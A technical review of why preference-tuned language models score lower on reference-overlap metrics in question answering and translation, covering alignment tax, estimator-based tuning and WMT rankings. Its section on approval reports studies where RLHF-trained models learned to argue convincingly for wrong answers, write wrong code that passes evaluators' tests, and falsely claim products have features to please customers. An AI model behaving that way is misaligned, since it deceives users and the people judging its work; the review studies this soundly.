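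## Question answering: extra words, lost accuracy and misleading approval

A summary is rarely just right or wrong, but most factual questions have a right answer, so researchers can check why a tuned model's answers overlap less with the reference answers. The model may word correct answers differently or add to them, or it may get more questions wrong. If people also approve of the wrong answers, approval can rise while accuracy falls.

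### Correct answers that do not match

Researchers usually score factual question answering with exact match and token F1. Exact match is 1 if the answer is identical to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words, using the same formula as the $F_1$ version of ROUGE-1. Both ignore capitalization, punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Adlakha and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, give the example of GPT-3.5's answer to "Where are One Direction from?" The reference answer is "London, England", and the model's answer begins "One Direction are from London, England". Its exact match score is 0. Two of its six words match the two words of the reference, so

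$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 2}{6 + 2} = 0.5$$

The full answer goes on to mention Mullingar, a town in Ireland, and the extra words lower its F1 to 0.36. The wrong answer "Manchester, England" would score 0.5, the same as the correct sentence.

Adlakha and colleagues had four graduate students judge 1,200 answers by four instruction-following models. The students accepted 961 answers as correct, but only 22% of those exactly matched the reference. Nearly half of the correct answers had an F1 of 0.3 or less, and 61% of these low-scoring answers were simply more elaborate than the reference. Only one of the 239 wrong answers was an exact match.

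Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how much such mismatches distort comparisons between systems. They put 301 questions from Google searches to 12 systems. They judged the answers themselves, without knowing which system had written which, and could use a search engine to check.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | Judged correct |
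|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples in the prompt | 12.6% | 27.5 | 71.4% |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples in the prompt | 33.9% | 50.5 | 75.8% |
| FiD | 47.8% | 55.4 | 64.8% |
| EMDR² | 53.2% | 62.6 | 73.1% |

FiD and EMDR² look up Wikipedia passages before they answer. The InstructGPT model was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. It scored far below the other systems on exact match, but human judges rated it about as good as the best of them. With 301 questions, each percentage in the last column has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

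The two InstructGPT rows come from the same model. Adding examples to the prompt raised exact match by 21 points but accuracy by only four, so most of the increase in exact match came from copying the format of the reference answers.

Kamalloo and colleagues did not test the pre-RLHF version of the model, so their results cannot show that preference tuning caused the low scores. Adlakha and colleagues' results suggest that SFT alone can produce low scores. They compared F1 with recall on a dataset whose reference answers average two words. Llama 2 Chat, which has been through RLHF, had an F1 of 9.8 and a recall of 59.3. Alpaca, which was trained only to imitate answers generated by GPT-3, had an F1 of 19.5 and a recall of 48.8. FiD had about 54 on both.

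Recall, which does not penalise extra words, correlated better with the students' judgements than F1 did (0.60 against 0.47). But extra words can add errors, and an answer that named both London and Manchester would get full recall even if only one was correct. Kamalloo and colleagues judged 86 of InstructGPT's answers wrong when the prompt had no examples, and 47 of those contained claims they could not trace to a source.

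Word matching also misses more on some questions than on others. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023) compared five systems on two datasets. On Natural Questions, the source of Kamalloo and colleagues' test, human judgments ranked the systems differently from word-matching scores, but on TriviaQA the two rankings were the same. Overlap scores have even more trouble with open-ended questions. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) tested four open models on 11,515 Reddit questions, and every model's BLEU score was below 1%.

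### Lower benchmark scores after RLHF

Sometimes a tuned model actually gets worse at a task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made the original InstructGPT models by tuning GPT-3 on requests from its customers. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but PPO lowered scores on several standard tests, a drop that the paper calls an "alignment tax".

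The team reduced this cost by mixing ordinary text into the reinforcement learning. Alongside the penalised reward $R(x,y)$, the model also earned credit for predicting passages $z$ from GPT-3's original training data:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,y)\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi(z)\right], \qquad \gamma = 27.8$$

These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models with examples in the prompt:

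| Test and score | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a paragraph (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, questions that need reasoning over a paragraph (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a text continues (accuracy) | 79.1% | 74.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% |
| French-to-English translation (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

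The SFT column is only a rough baseline for PPO's effect, because PPO started from a different SFT model, trained for fewer epochs and partly on pretraining text.

Adding pretraining text fully reversed the loss on SQuADv2 and more than reversed it on HellaSwag. It recovered about three quarters of the loss on DROP and in translation. Without examples in the prompt, it recovered less of the loss, with 78% on SQuADv2, 69% in translation and only 15% on DROP.

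The questions, reference answers and scoring rules were the same for both PPO versions, and labellers liked the two about equally. If the scores had fallen only because people prefer answers that score poorly on these tests, raising the scores again should have made the answers less popular. That did not happen, which suggests that PPO training had caused damage that was not needed to satisfy people's preferences.

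Some of that damage could still have been to the format of the answers. Pretraining on ordinary text teaches a model to continue the pattern in its prompt, so it will give short answers after short examples. The results on DROP fit this explanation, since the repair worked much better when the prompt contained examples.

Verbose answers cannot lower a model's score on HellaSwag, because the model writes nothing in that test. It chooses between four endings according to the probability it gives each one. With about 10,000 questions, the fall from 79.1% to 75.9% is too large to be chance, so at least some of the loss was in the model's ability to predict text. But the model trained with SFT alone scored even lower, so reinforcement learning was not the only cause.

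A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute for training on pretraining text. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value and measured the penalty against the original GPT-3 model. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not fully recover, and reward fell sharply. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to answers to the custom 
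ers' requests used in training, so it does not directly prevent changes in how the model handles a French sentence or a SQuADv2 paragraph. Pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

RLHF improved some scores and made the model more accurate at some tasks. On customers' requests that should use only the information provided, such as summarising a text, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On summarisation, the largest model's ROUGE-L rose from 0.196 for GPT-3 to 0.227 after PPO. But the paper gives identical ROUGE-L figures for news articles and Reddit posts, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

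### Wrong answers that people approve of

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. Each question was about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and had one right and one wrong option. A version of Llama 2 7B chose an option and wrote an argument for it. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on example arguments (SFT), then tuned it with PPO. In one run, the reward model had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. In another, it had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments.

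They also tuned a model that writes programs. Its reward depended only on whether a program passed the problem's two easiest tests. This imitates how people tend to check code, but it is not a learned model of their preferences.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes for each question, and ten students, who had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgements.

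| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Mistaken judgements, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), which discusses the experiment, reports a 1.8-point drop for the model tuned on Chatbot Arena votes.

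A short formula shows how approval can rise without any gain in accuracy. Let $c$ be the share of answers that are correct, $a$ the share of correct answers that people approve and $f$ the share of wrong answers that they approve. Then

$$\text{approval} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

If half the answers are correct both before and after tuning, and $a$ stays the same, a rise in $f$ from 46.7% to 70.2% adds almost 12 percentage points to approval.

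Before RLHF, the model's argument for a wrong option might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and evaluators found their invented evidence more convincing. Its programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, and wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

Approval can also fail to reflect an improvement in accuracy. In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct. Accuracy improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. In question answering, this was partly because the reward did not improve the explanations, which left evaluators unsure.

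The question-answering result calls for caution for two reasons. First, evaluators had three minutes, but a 5,000-token passage takes roughly 15 minutes to read, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Second, the paper's list of training inputs includes the question and the options but not the passage. If that list is complete, the model had little means of learning to answer more accurately and could improve mainly by arguing better. The increase in approval of wrong answers would still be real, but training might improve accuracy on tasks where the model is given the evidence.

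*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated shop where an assistant helps a customer who wants a particular feature. The assistant is sometimes told whether the cheapest product has it. When told that the product lacked the feature, Llama 3 8B still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% after RLHF aimed at immediate customer satisfaction. When the model wasn't told either way, such claims rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

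Liang and colleagues also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability the model assigned to each claim being true. They concluded that tuning had mainly changed what the model told customers, not its ability to tell true claims from false ones. The size of the effect may not be typical, because a language model classified the assistant's claims and the experiment rewarded the assistant unusually directly for pleasing answers.

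Approval can also depend on when people give it. In a shopping experiment, *RLHS* (2025) had people rate an assistant just after deciding whether to buy, then again once they knew the outcome. Satisfaction with the RLHF-tuned assistant dropped significantly at the second rating. That assistant's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the decision served the customer.

More recent work questions whether labellers' answers always express a stable preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that, for 18.6% of prompts, excluding highly inconsistent labellers reversed the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful. These value judgements may be less stable than judgements about facts, but people also disagree about what truthfulness involves. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 49% of respondents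 asked for truthful answers, but some meant claims with sources, others meant expert opinion and others wanted unpopular views. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), earlier research on Anthropic's preference data found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs.

Human preference is therefore good evidence of quality only when people can notice the errors that matter. The judges of Reddit summaries were fairly well placed to notice them because the posts were short enough to read, and when they rated accuracy separately, it did not fall after tuning. With a long passage, a complex program or a product whose details the customer cannot see, approval partly measures how convincing an answer is. Wen and colleagues do not report overlap scores, but an answer that argues for the wrong option would usually fail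 to match a correct reference answer, and its low score would be a useful warning.

### Two small tests: radiology reports and programming questions

Al Nahian and Kavuluru (2024), in *Clinical Reading Comprehension with Encoder-Decoder Models Enhanced by Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train models that answer questions by copying a passage from a radiology report. They built the preference pairs without human comparisons. The preferred answer in each pair was the reference answer, and the rejected one was either an SFT model's mistake or a wrong passage chosen by rule.

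They tried three kinds of preference data on each of three models. Token F1 on the test set rose in all nine cases, by between 0.1 and 2.9 points. Exact match rose in seven cases and fell in two, but no change exceeded 1.5 points, and with 894 test questions, differences that small could be due to chance. On the development set, exact match fell for the strongest model with all three kinds of data. A rise in F1 is expected when the preferred answer is always the reference, and it does not show what doctors would prefer.

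In *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024) used human feedback from votes on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. They tuned GPT Neo, a very small model with 125 million parameters, on Python questions and answers that contained no code. Each model wrote ten answers to each validation question.

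| Average score | After SFT | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.0484 | 0.0489 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.1903 | 0.1884 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.0237 | 0.0230 |
| BERTScore, a neural measure of similar meaning | 0.9483 | 0.9493 |
| Reward used in training | 0.126 | 0.187 |
| Second reward model, not used in training | −0.02 | 0.40 |

Both rewards rose, while the overlap scores changed very little and in different directions. If we take the best score among each question's ten answers, BLEU and both ROUGE scores were slightly higher after RLHF. So a researcher could report either a small fall or a small rise in ROUGE from the same experiment.

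Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk also labelled the answers to 100 questions as useful or not, and used the labels to compare the scores rather than the models. After SFT, ROUGE-1 was better than the training reward at ranking a useful answer near the top, but after RLHF the reward was slightly better. ROUGE similarly stopped being useful for choosing between a tuned model's Reddit summaries, although 100 questions are too few to confirm the pattern here. The paper does not report whether RLHF produced more useful answers, so the higher reward is the only sign of improvement.

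### Finding out why a score fell

The exact-match score is approximately the share of answers that are correct, $c$, multiplied by the share of correct answers that match a reference, $m$. A researcher who measures both can separate lost accuracy from changes in wording. Measuring people's approval of right and wrong answers separately then shows whether their preferences are misleading.

1. Put the same questions to the starting model and the tuned model, with the same prompts and temperature. Sample from all the questions, including those on which both models matched the reference. Looking only at lost matches would hide any questions that the tuned model newly gets right.

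2. Ask people to check whether each sampled answer is correct. Give them the source material and enough time to read it, and do not tell them which model wrote the answer. They should not reject a correct answer because it differs from the reference.

3. Divide the change in exact match into a part due to accuracy and a part due to wording. With subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after,

$$c_1 m_1 - c_0 m_0 = m_0\,(c_1 - c_0) + c_1\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

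Kamalloo and colleagues' figures for InstructGPT illustrate this, although they compare two prompts rather than two stages of training. Removing the examples from the prompt lowered exact match by 21.3 points. Lower accuracy accounts for about 2.0 of those points and different wording for the other 19.3.

4. If $m$ fell, ask both models for an answer of a few words, or put short examples in the prompt. A difference that disappears was mostly a matter of length or format. If it remains, look for synonyms, different levels of detail and correct answers missing from the references.

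5. If $c$ fell, test the same knowledge with multiple-choice questions scored by the model's probabilities, which removes the effect of how it writes. Then repeat the tuning with pretraining text mixed in. If accuracy recovers and people like the answers as much as before, the loss was an avoidable side effect of training.

6. Show the answers to a second group of people under ordinary conditions, without the reference answers, and calculate approval separately for correct and wrong answers. A rise in approval of wrong answers means that some of the apparent improvement comes from persuasion. If $c$ holds steady or rises, $m$ falls, and approval rises only for correct answers, the model has moved away from the references' wording without misleading anyone.

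## ALMA-R: a translator tuned away from its reference translations

Reference-free quality estimators make preferences between translations easy to collect, because they score a translation using only the source text. In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) used two of them to tune ALMA, an open translation model built on Llama 2 and already trained with SFT on human translations. The tuned model, ALMA-R, scored higher on the estimators, but its BLEU score for translation from English fell by almost five points.

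### How good the references are

Xu and colleagues first examined the quality of human reference translations. They took 2,009 sentences per direction from FLORES-200, a collection of professional translations, pairing English with German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. The 13-billion-parameter version of ALMA and GPT-4 translated the same sentences, and two large estimators, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored both the references and the model translations.

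| Translation | Into English: KIWI-XXL | Into English: XCOMET | From English: KIWI-XXL | From English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 85.3 | 88.8 | 87.9 | 94.4 |
| ALMA 13B | 88.3 | 92.7 | 85.6 | 93.1 |
| GPT-4 | 89.2 | 94.7 | 87.3 | 94.2 |

The references had the lowest scores for translation into English. They had the highest scores for translation from English, although ALMA's translation still beat the reference on 35% to 42% of those sentences, depending on the estimator.

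The way FLORES-200 was made may explain the difference. Translators put English sentences from Wikimedia sites into other languages. In a test of translation into English, the "source" is therefore the translation and the "reference" is the original sentence, so a translator's mistake makes the reference a less accurate match for the source.

The paper's example of a flawed reference seems to be such a case. The English reference reads "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", and Xu and colleagues fault it for not spelling out the abbreviation, which stands for Haiti's electoral council. Michel Martelly was Haiti's president, and the sentence is about the fifth council of his presidency. In the Chinese version, he has been selected for the council for the fifth time, probably because the translator misread the English. ALMA and GPT-4 both reproduce that reading. An estimator that compares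 translations only with the Chinese will still score the machine versions higher.

Expert raters have rated human translations above machine translations. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) reports expert error scores from the 2020 competition at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25. From English to German, three human translations score between 0.75 and 1.41, and the best machine system scores 2.02. From Chinese to English, the human translations score 3.43 and 3.62, and the best system scores 5.03. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) found that automatic scores agreed much less with such expert ratings once human translations were included in the comparison. That is a reason to distrust estimators when they compare human translations with machine ones, as Xu and colleagues had them do.

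Machine translation has improved since 2020, though. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that human references reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. They were clearly best for Icelandic and Estonian, but ten machine systems scored higher for Chinese. How the references are produced may also matter. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic evaluator ranked human translations highest of all entries when they were made by correcting a draft, with an average rank of 1.3. Those written from scratch averaged 13.3. Human judgements were not yet available to check that result.

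### Preference pairs and a two-part loss

For each FLORES sentence, Xu and colleagues compared the reference translation with GPT-4's and ALMA's. They averaged the two estimators' scores, labeled the highest-scoring translation preferred and the lowest rejected, and dropped the middle one. The reference came first in only 17% of cases for German and 27% for Czech, with the other languages between those figures. If the three sources had been equally good, each would have come first about a third of the time.

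Xu and colleagues added about 1,600 human choices between translations by Google Translate and GPT-4, into German and Chinese only. These choices barely changed the results. In translation from English, the average XCOMET score was 94.05 with them and 93.95 without them. Xu and colleagues suggest that many ties and possible bias among the labellers limited the effect, and mention cases where an author preferred GPT-4's translation but the labellers chose Google's. ALMA-R therefore learned almost entirely from estimators, and people influenced it mainly through the ratings that others had used to train those estimators.

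The training method, contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), uses this loss for a preferred translation $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$L_{\text{CPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \beta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big) - \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

The sigmoid term is the DPO loss without the starting model $\pi_0$. Leaving out $\pi_0$ roughly halves the memory and computation, because training no longer runs a second model. Xu and colleagues justify the change by showing that this term is an upper bound on the DPO loss, up to a constant, if an ideal model that always gives the preferred translation replaces $\pi_0$.

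The final term is ordinary SFT on the preferred translation. Without it, the model could reduce the loss by making both translations less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability fell more. Unlike a KL penalty, neither term penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The formula for the optimum under a KL penalty therefore does not apply to ALMA-R, and there is less to keep the model close to the phrasing it learned from human translations.

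The method worked well only when the rejected translations were themselves good, evidently because the model learned more from small flaws than from obvious errors. When Xu and colleagues replaced the rejected translations with copies of the preferred ones, damaged by deleting and swapping words at random, the average XCOMET score for translation from English was 92.80, hardly above the untuned model's 92.76.

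### Overlap before and after tuning

These are the average results on the WMT test sets from 2021 and 2022:

| Model and further training | From English: BLEU | From English: XCOMET | Into English: BLEU | Into English: XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA 13B | 31.87 | 92.76 | 35.82 | 86.74 |
| SFT on preferred translations | 30.90 | 92.54 | 36.53 | 88.40 |
| DPO | 30.87 | 92.25 | 35.28 | 86.58 |
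| CPO (ALMA-R) | 27.03 | 94.05 | 35.45 | 89.11 |
| ALMA 7B | 29.78 | 91.67 | 34.31 | 84.23 |
| CPO (ALMA-R) | 25.41 | 92.47 | 34.59 | 87.92 |

The 13B model's BLEU fell by 3.8 to 6.1 points on translations from English into each of the five languages, while its XCOMET score rose for all five. On translations into English, average BLEU fell slightly for the 13B model and rose slightly for the 7B model.

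Icelandic accounts for much of this difference. In translation from Icelandic into English, the 13B model's BLEU rose from about 37.0 to 39.7, but it fell for the other four languages. The 7B model's BLEU rose three points for Icelandic and one for German, and fell for the other three. Icelandic also had the least training data, and ALMA's translations from it into English had the lowest XCOMET score. The rise in overlap therefore fits the earlier example of a weaker starting model. SFT on the preferred translations produced almost the same gain on Icelandic, which suggests that the gain came from imitating better examples rather than learning to avoid the rejected ones.

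The 7B model's improvement in XCOMET, from 84.23 to 87.92, is probably overstated. Its starting average includes a score of 83.94 for Chinese, which seems too low because DPO supposedly raised it to 89.22 while barely changing the other quality scores for Chinese. If the Chinese score started at about 89, the average improved by about 2.7 points instead of 3.7.

DPO reduced the 13B model's overlap with the reference translations, as measured by BLEU, in both directions without improving its average estimator scores.

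Poor references are unlikely to be the main reason for ALMA-R's lower BLEU. If they were, BLEU should have fallen most where the references were worst. By the estimators' scores, the references were worse than ALMA's translations into English and slightly better than its translations from English, but BLEU fell far more for translations from English.

Different wording better explains the drop in BLEU. Xu and colleagues also used BLEURT and COMET-22, two neural scores that use the reference. In translations from English, COMET-22 rose from 87.00 to 87.74 and BLEURT from 75.02 to 76.04 while BLEU fell, as expected if ALMA-R conveyed the same content in other words. But the paper does not report the length of the translations, so added words could account for part of the drop.

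### Four hundred sentences rated by people

Xu and colleagues had four bilingual raters score translations of 400 of the 1,875 Chinese-to-English test sentences. Each rater scored ALMA's and ALMA-R's translations of 100 sentences from 0 to 6, seeing the two in random order. ALMA's translations averaged 4.86 and ALMA-R's averaged 5.16. ALMA-R's translation was better for 37.5% of the sentences (about 150) and ALMA's for 22.2% (about 89), with ties in the rest. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

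On the full Chinese-to-English test set, BLEU fell from 25.46 to 23.23, yet people preferred the translations that shared fewer words with the references. The main weakness is that only one person rated each sentence, so the test doesn't measure how much raters agree.

Xu and colleagues ran no human test on translation from English, where BLEU fell most and the automatic scores conflict. The paper cites a calibration that estimates, from the size of the score difference between two systems, how often people agree with a metric about which is better. ALMA-R led by 1.29 points in XCOMET, where a lead of 1.24 corresponds to 80% agreement. The untuned model led by 4.84 points in BLEU, where a lead of 3.35 corresponds to 85% agreement. The two predictions cannot both be right, and the one from XCOMET is less trustworthy than usual because XCOMET was used in choosing the training data.

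### Tuning and testing on related estimators

The main objection to ALMA-R's estimator scores is that the model may have learned to produce text the estimators score highly without translating better. Xu and colleagues offer several replies besides the human test.

When the model was retrained on preferences from KIWI-XXL alone and scored with XCOMET, its average score on translations from English still rose from 92.76 to 93.97. But the two estimators belong to the same family and could make the same mistakes, so the improvement in BLEURT, which comes from a different family, is stronger evidence.

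Xu and colleagues also argue that raising an estimator's score without real improvement must be hard, since DPO and SFT on the same data failed to raise it. Their other results weaken this argument, because SFT did raise the scores for translation into English, and DPO raised them in both directions once they added CPO's final term. Plain DPO may have failed only because it was a poor way to optimise for the estimators' scores. A more effective method could produce real improvements and also exploit the estimators' errors.

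*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term metric interference for the underlying problem, in which the same metric, or a related one, influences a system's output and then evaluates it. The paper counts preference tuning as an indirect form of this interference. In the main experiment, the translation model Tower generated 20 candidate translations of each sentence, and the researchers used COMET to pick the one that agreed best with the rest. From English to Chinese, this raised COMET from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21 and chrF from 43.23 to 39.75.

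Selecting translations with BLEURT also made the COMET scores of individual translations too high relative to chrF, though less so than selecting with COMET. BLEURT and COMET scores have a correlation of 0.75, so ALMA-R's gain in BLEURT is not fully independent evidence either. Pombal and colleagues found the same distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings. They expect indirect interference, such as preference tuning, to have a weaker effect than selecting translations directly with a metric.

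The same experiments show that an estimator can also raise overlap. Pombal and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on 80,000 translations from a pool of ten million. BLEU from English to Chinese was 26.16 when COMET-Kiwi selected the translations and 21.70 when they were selected at random. The estimator had filtered out bad training examples for a weak translator, whereas Tower's usual output was already good.

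Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CRPO*, continued the work on ALMA but left the question of overlap open. They sampled 64 translations of each sentence from the 7B model, scored them with smaller versions of XCOMET and COMET-Kiwi, and chose training pairs by

$$\text{CR+} = K\,\big[r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big] + \log \frac{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)}, \qquad K = 50$$

The formula gives more points to pairs in which the better translation scores much higher but the model is more likely to write the worse one. A lead of 0.02 in the estimators' score adds one point, and a worse translation that is 20 times as likely as the better one adds three. DPO with an added SFT term then raised the average XCOMET score from 0.920 to 0.931, and the method also scored higher than competing methods on BLEURT.

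This selection is designed to teach the model to use translations it would rarely have written. If its usual phrasing came from the references, overlap with them should fall. But Cui and colleagues report neither BLEU nor a human test, so their results show only that estimators score the new translations higher. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a better check for systems that use an estimator to pick translations, which is to pick with one estimator and then evaluate with BLEU, chrF++, several neural scores and, for at least one language pair, human judges.

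### Human rankings at WMT

WMT's human evaluations can show whether a system that leads on the estimators also leads with human judges, and how far each automatic score can be trusted. For WMT 2024, *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024) reports how well different scores reproduced the human ranking of systems, on a scale where guessing would give about 0.5. The overlap scores were useful but clearly worse, with BLEU at 0.66 and chrF at 0.69, compared with 0.82 for BLEURT and 0.83 for COMET-22. In that competition's English-to-Chinese task, human judges rated GPT-4 best, ahead of a larger Tower model that used COMET to choose its translations.

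Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter entry in the 2025 competition, was trained using GRPO with rewards from two estimators, XCOMET-XXL and a large language model prompted to grade translations. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis et al., 2025) ranked the entries using metrics closely related to both rewards, and warned that this could inflate the scores of systems optimised for such metrics. It ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every human-evaluated language pair except English to Bhojpuri.

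Professional annotators then marked errors in the translations and, for most language pairs, scored the translations from 0 to 100. Shy-hunyuan-MT shared first place in only two of the 16 pairs, English to Italian and English to Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, reached the top group in 14 pairs.

| Language pair | Shy-hunyuan-MT, human score | Gemini 2.5 Pro, human score | Human reference, human score |
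|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 87.1 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| English to Russian | 80.2 | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| English to Japanese | 79.9 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| English to Icelandic | 63.2 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 3.2 | 60.6 | 78.5 |

The estimators had exaggerated Shy-hunyuan-MT's lead, but it was still a strong system. Among entries limited to public data and at most 20 billion parameters, it was the best in ten language pairs, and people scored it above the human reference in seven. The competition did not include the model as it was before GRPO, so the results cannot show how much the tuning contributed.

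The estimators fail most clearly on Egyptian Arabic. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead, an error that estimators would probably miss because their input usually doesn't specify which variety the user asked for. Among the 18 machine systems that people scored for this language pair, the automatic and human rankings had a correlation of about −0.27.

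Bhojpuri is a rare case where an overlap score can be compared with human scores. Kocmi and colleagues used chrF++ alone for it, because nobody had established whether the neural scores worked for the language. Across the 18 machine systems, the rank correlation between chrF++ and the human scores was about 0.83. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both. Shy-hunyuan-MT had the second-lowest chrF++ score and the lowest human score, 1.7 out of 100, so low overlap correctly indicated a bad translator here. However, the task was easier than usual for an overlap score because the systems differed so much in quality.

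The published rankings for most other language pairs do not include BLEU or chrF, so it is unknown whether Shy-hunyuan-MT, like ALMA-R, used fewer of the references' words than systems of similar quality.

### The same translator with a different preference

Wu, Nagata and colleagues (2024), in *Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation*, tuned ALMA 13B for the narrower purpose of stopping it from omitting or inventing content. They collected translations by people, ChatGPT and a commercial translation service, then used a program that matches words across languages to measure how much of the source each translation covered. They labeled the translation with the highest coverage as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected, and trained the model on these pairs with ordinary DPO. As in Xu and colleagues' data, many human translations were rejected.

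Overlap and estimated quality moved in the same direction this time. Average BLEU rose by 0.8 points and COMET by 0.2 for translation into English, while BLEU fell by 0.6 and COMET by 0.8 for translation from English.

The gains in overlap came from ALMA's worst translations. Wu and colleagues found that average BLEU rose from 15.7 to 18.9 on the 100 sentences in each direction where the untuned model had the lowest COMET scores, and hardly changed on the rest. For Chinese to English, three volunteers compared the two models' translations of these 100 sentences. They preferred the tuned model's in 39.7% of cases and the untuned model's in 11.3%. The share of translations with no omissions rose from 56% to 80%, and BLEU rose from 1.95 to 4.62. Restoring omitted content can improve both measures because it recovers the missing meaning along with words that appear in the reference.

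Part of this improvement is an artefact of the selection, since sentences chosen because one model did badly on them tend to score better when another model translates them. Over the whole Chinese-to-English test set, BLEU fell slightly, from 24.15 to 23.94, because small losses on the easier sentences outweighed the gain on the hardest.

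## Translation systems in which reinforcement learning raised overlap

ALMA-R's BLEU score fell, but reinforcement learning has brought the output of some other translation systems closer to the reference translations. In one case, the reward did not use references.

### Thirteen languages and no reference translations

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, tuned NLLB-200, a translation model from Meta that covers about 200 languages. They used versions with 600 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained each one separately for 13 target languages, on about 1,000 English sentences. For each sentence the model sampled 12 translations, and GRPO favoured those with the highest reward:

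$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_{\text{LaBSE}} + r_{\text{COMET-Kiwi}}\right)$$

LaBSE is a neural network that converts sentences in different languages into lists of numbers, and its score measures how similar the translation's list is to the source's. COMET-Kiwi is a model trained on professional translators' ratings to estimate translation quality.

On 1,012 test sentences, chrF++ rose for every language with both models. "Discriminability" in the table measures how well the reward ranked six versions of a translation, from the human reference through four damaged versions to nonsense. A value of 1 would mean a perfect correlation with that ranking.

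| Target language | Starting chrF++ (1.3B) | Discriminability | Gain (1.3B) | Gain (600M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | 14.5 | 0.885 | +5.03 | +3.94 |
| Basque | 49.9 | 0.947 | +2.57 | +2.44 |
| Swahili | 59.0 | 0.945 | +2.30 | +1.94 |
| Turkish | 56.1 | 0.940 | +1.80 | +0.91 |
| Tibetan | 26.5 | 0.872 | +1.33 | +3.01 |
| Czech | 55.2 | 0.955 | +1.29 | +0.50 |
| Bengali | 47.8 | 0.943 | +1.13 | +1.98 |
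| Simplified Chinese | 21.8 | 0.887 | +1.12 | +1.73 |
| Polish | 47.2 | 0.949 | +0.70 | +0.41 |
| Arabic | 54.4 | 0.964 | +0.68 | +0.08 |
| Japanese | 25.5 | 0.864 | +0.54 | +0.49 |
| Belarusian | 40.6 | 0.958 | +0.14 | +0.36 |
| Yoruba | 24.5 | 0.929 | +0.12 | +0.93 |

In the paper's comparison with SFT, the smaller model gained 0.10 for Arabic. BLEU also rose in most cases, but it fell slightly for the smaller model in Arabic, Belarusian and Polish.

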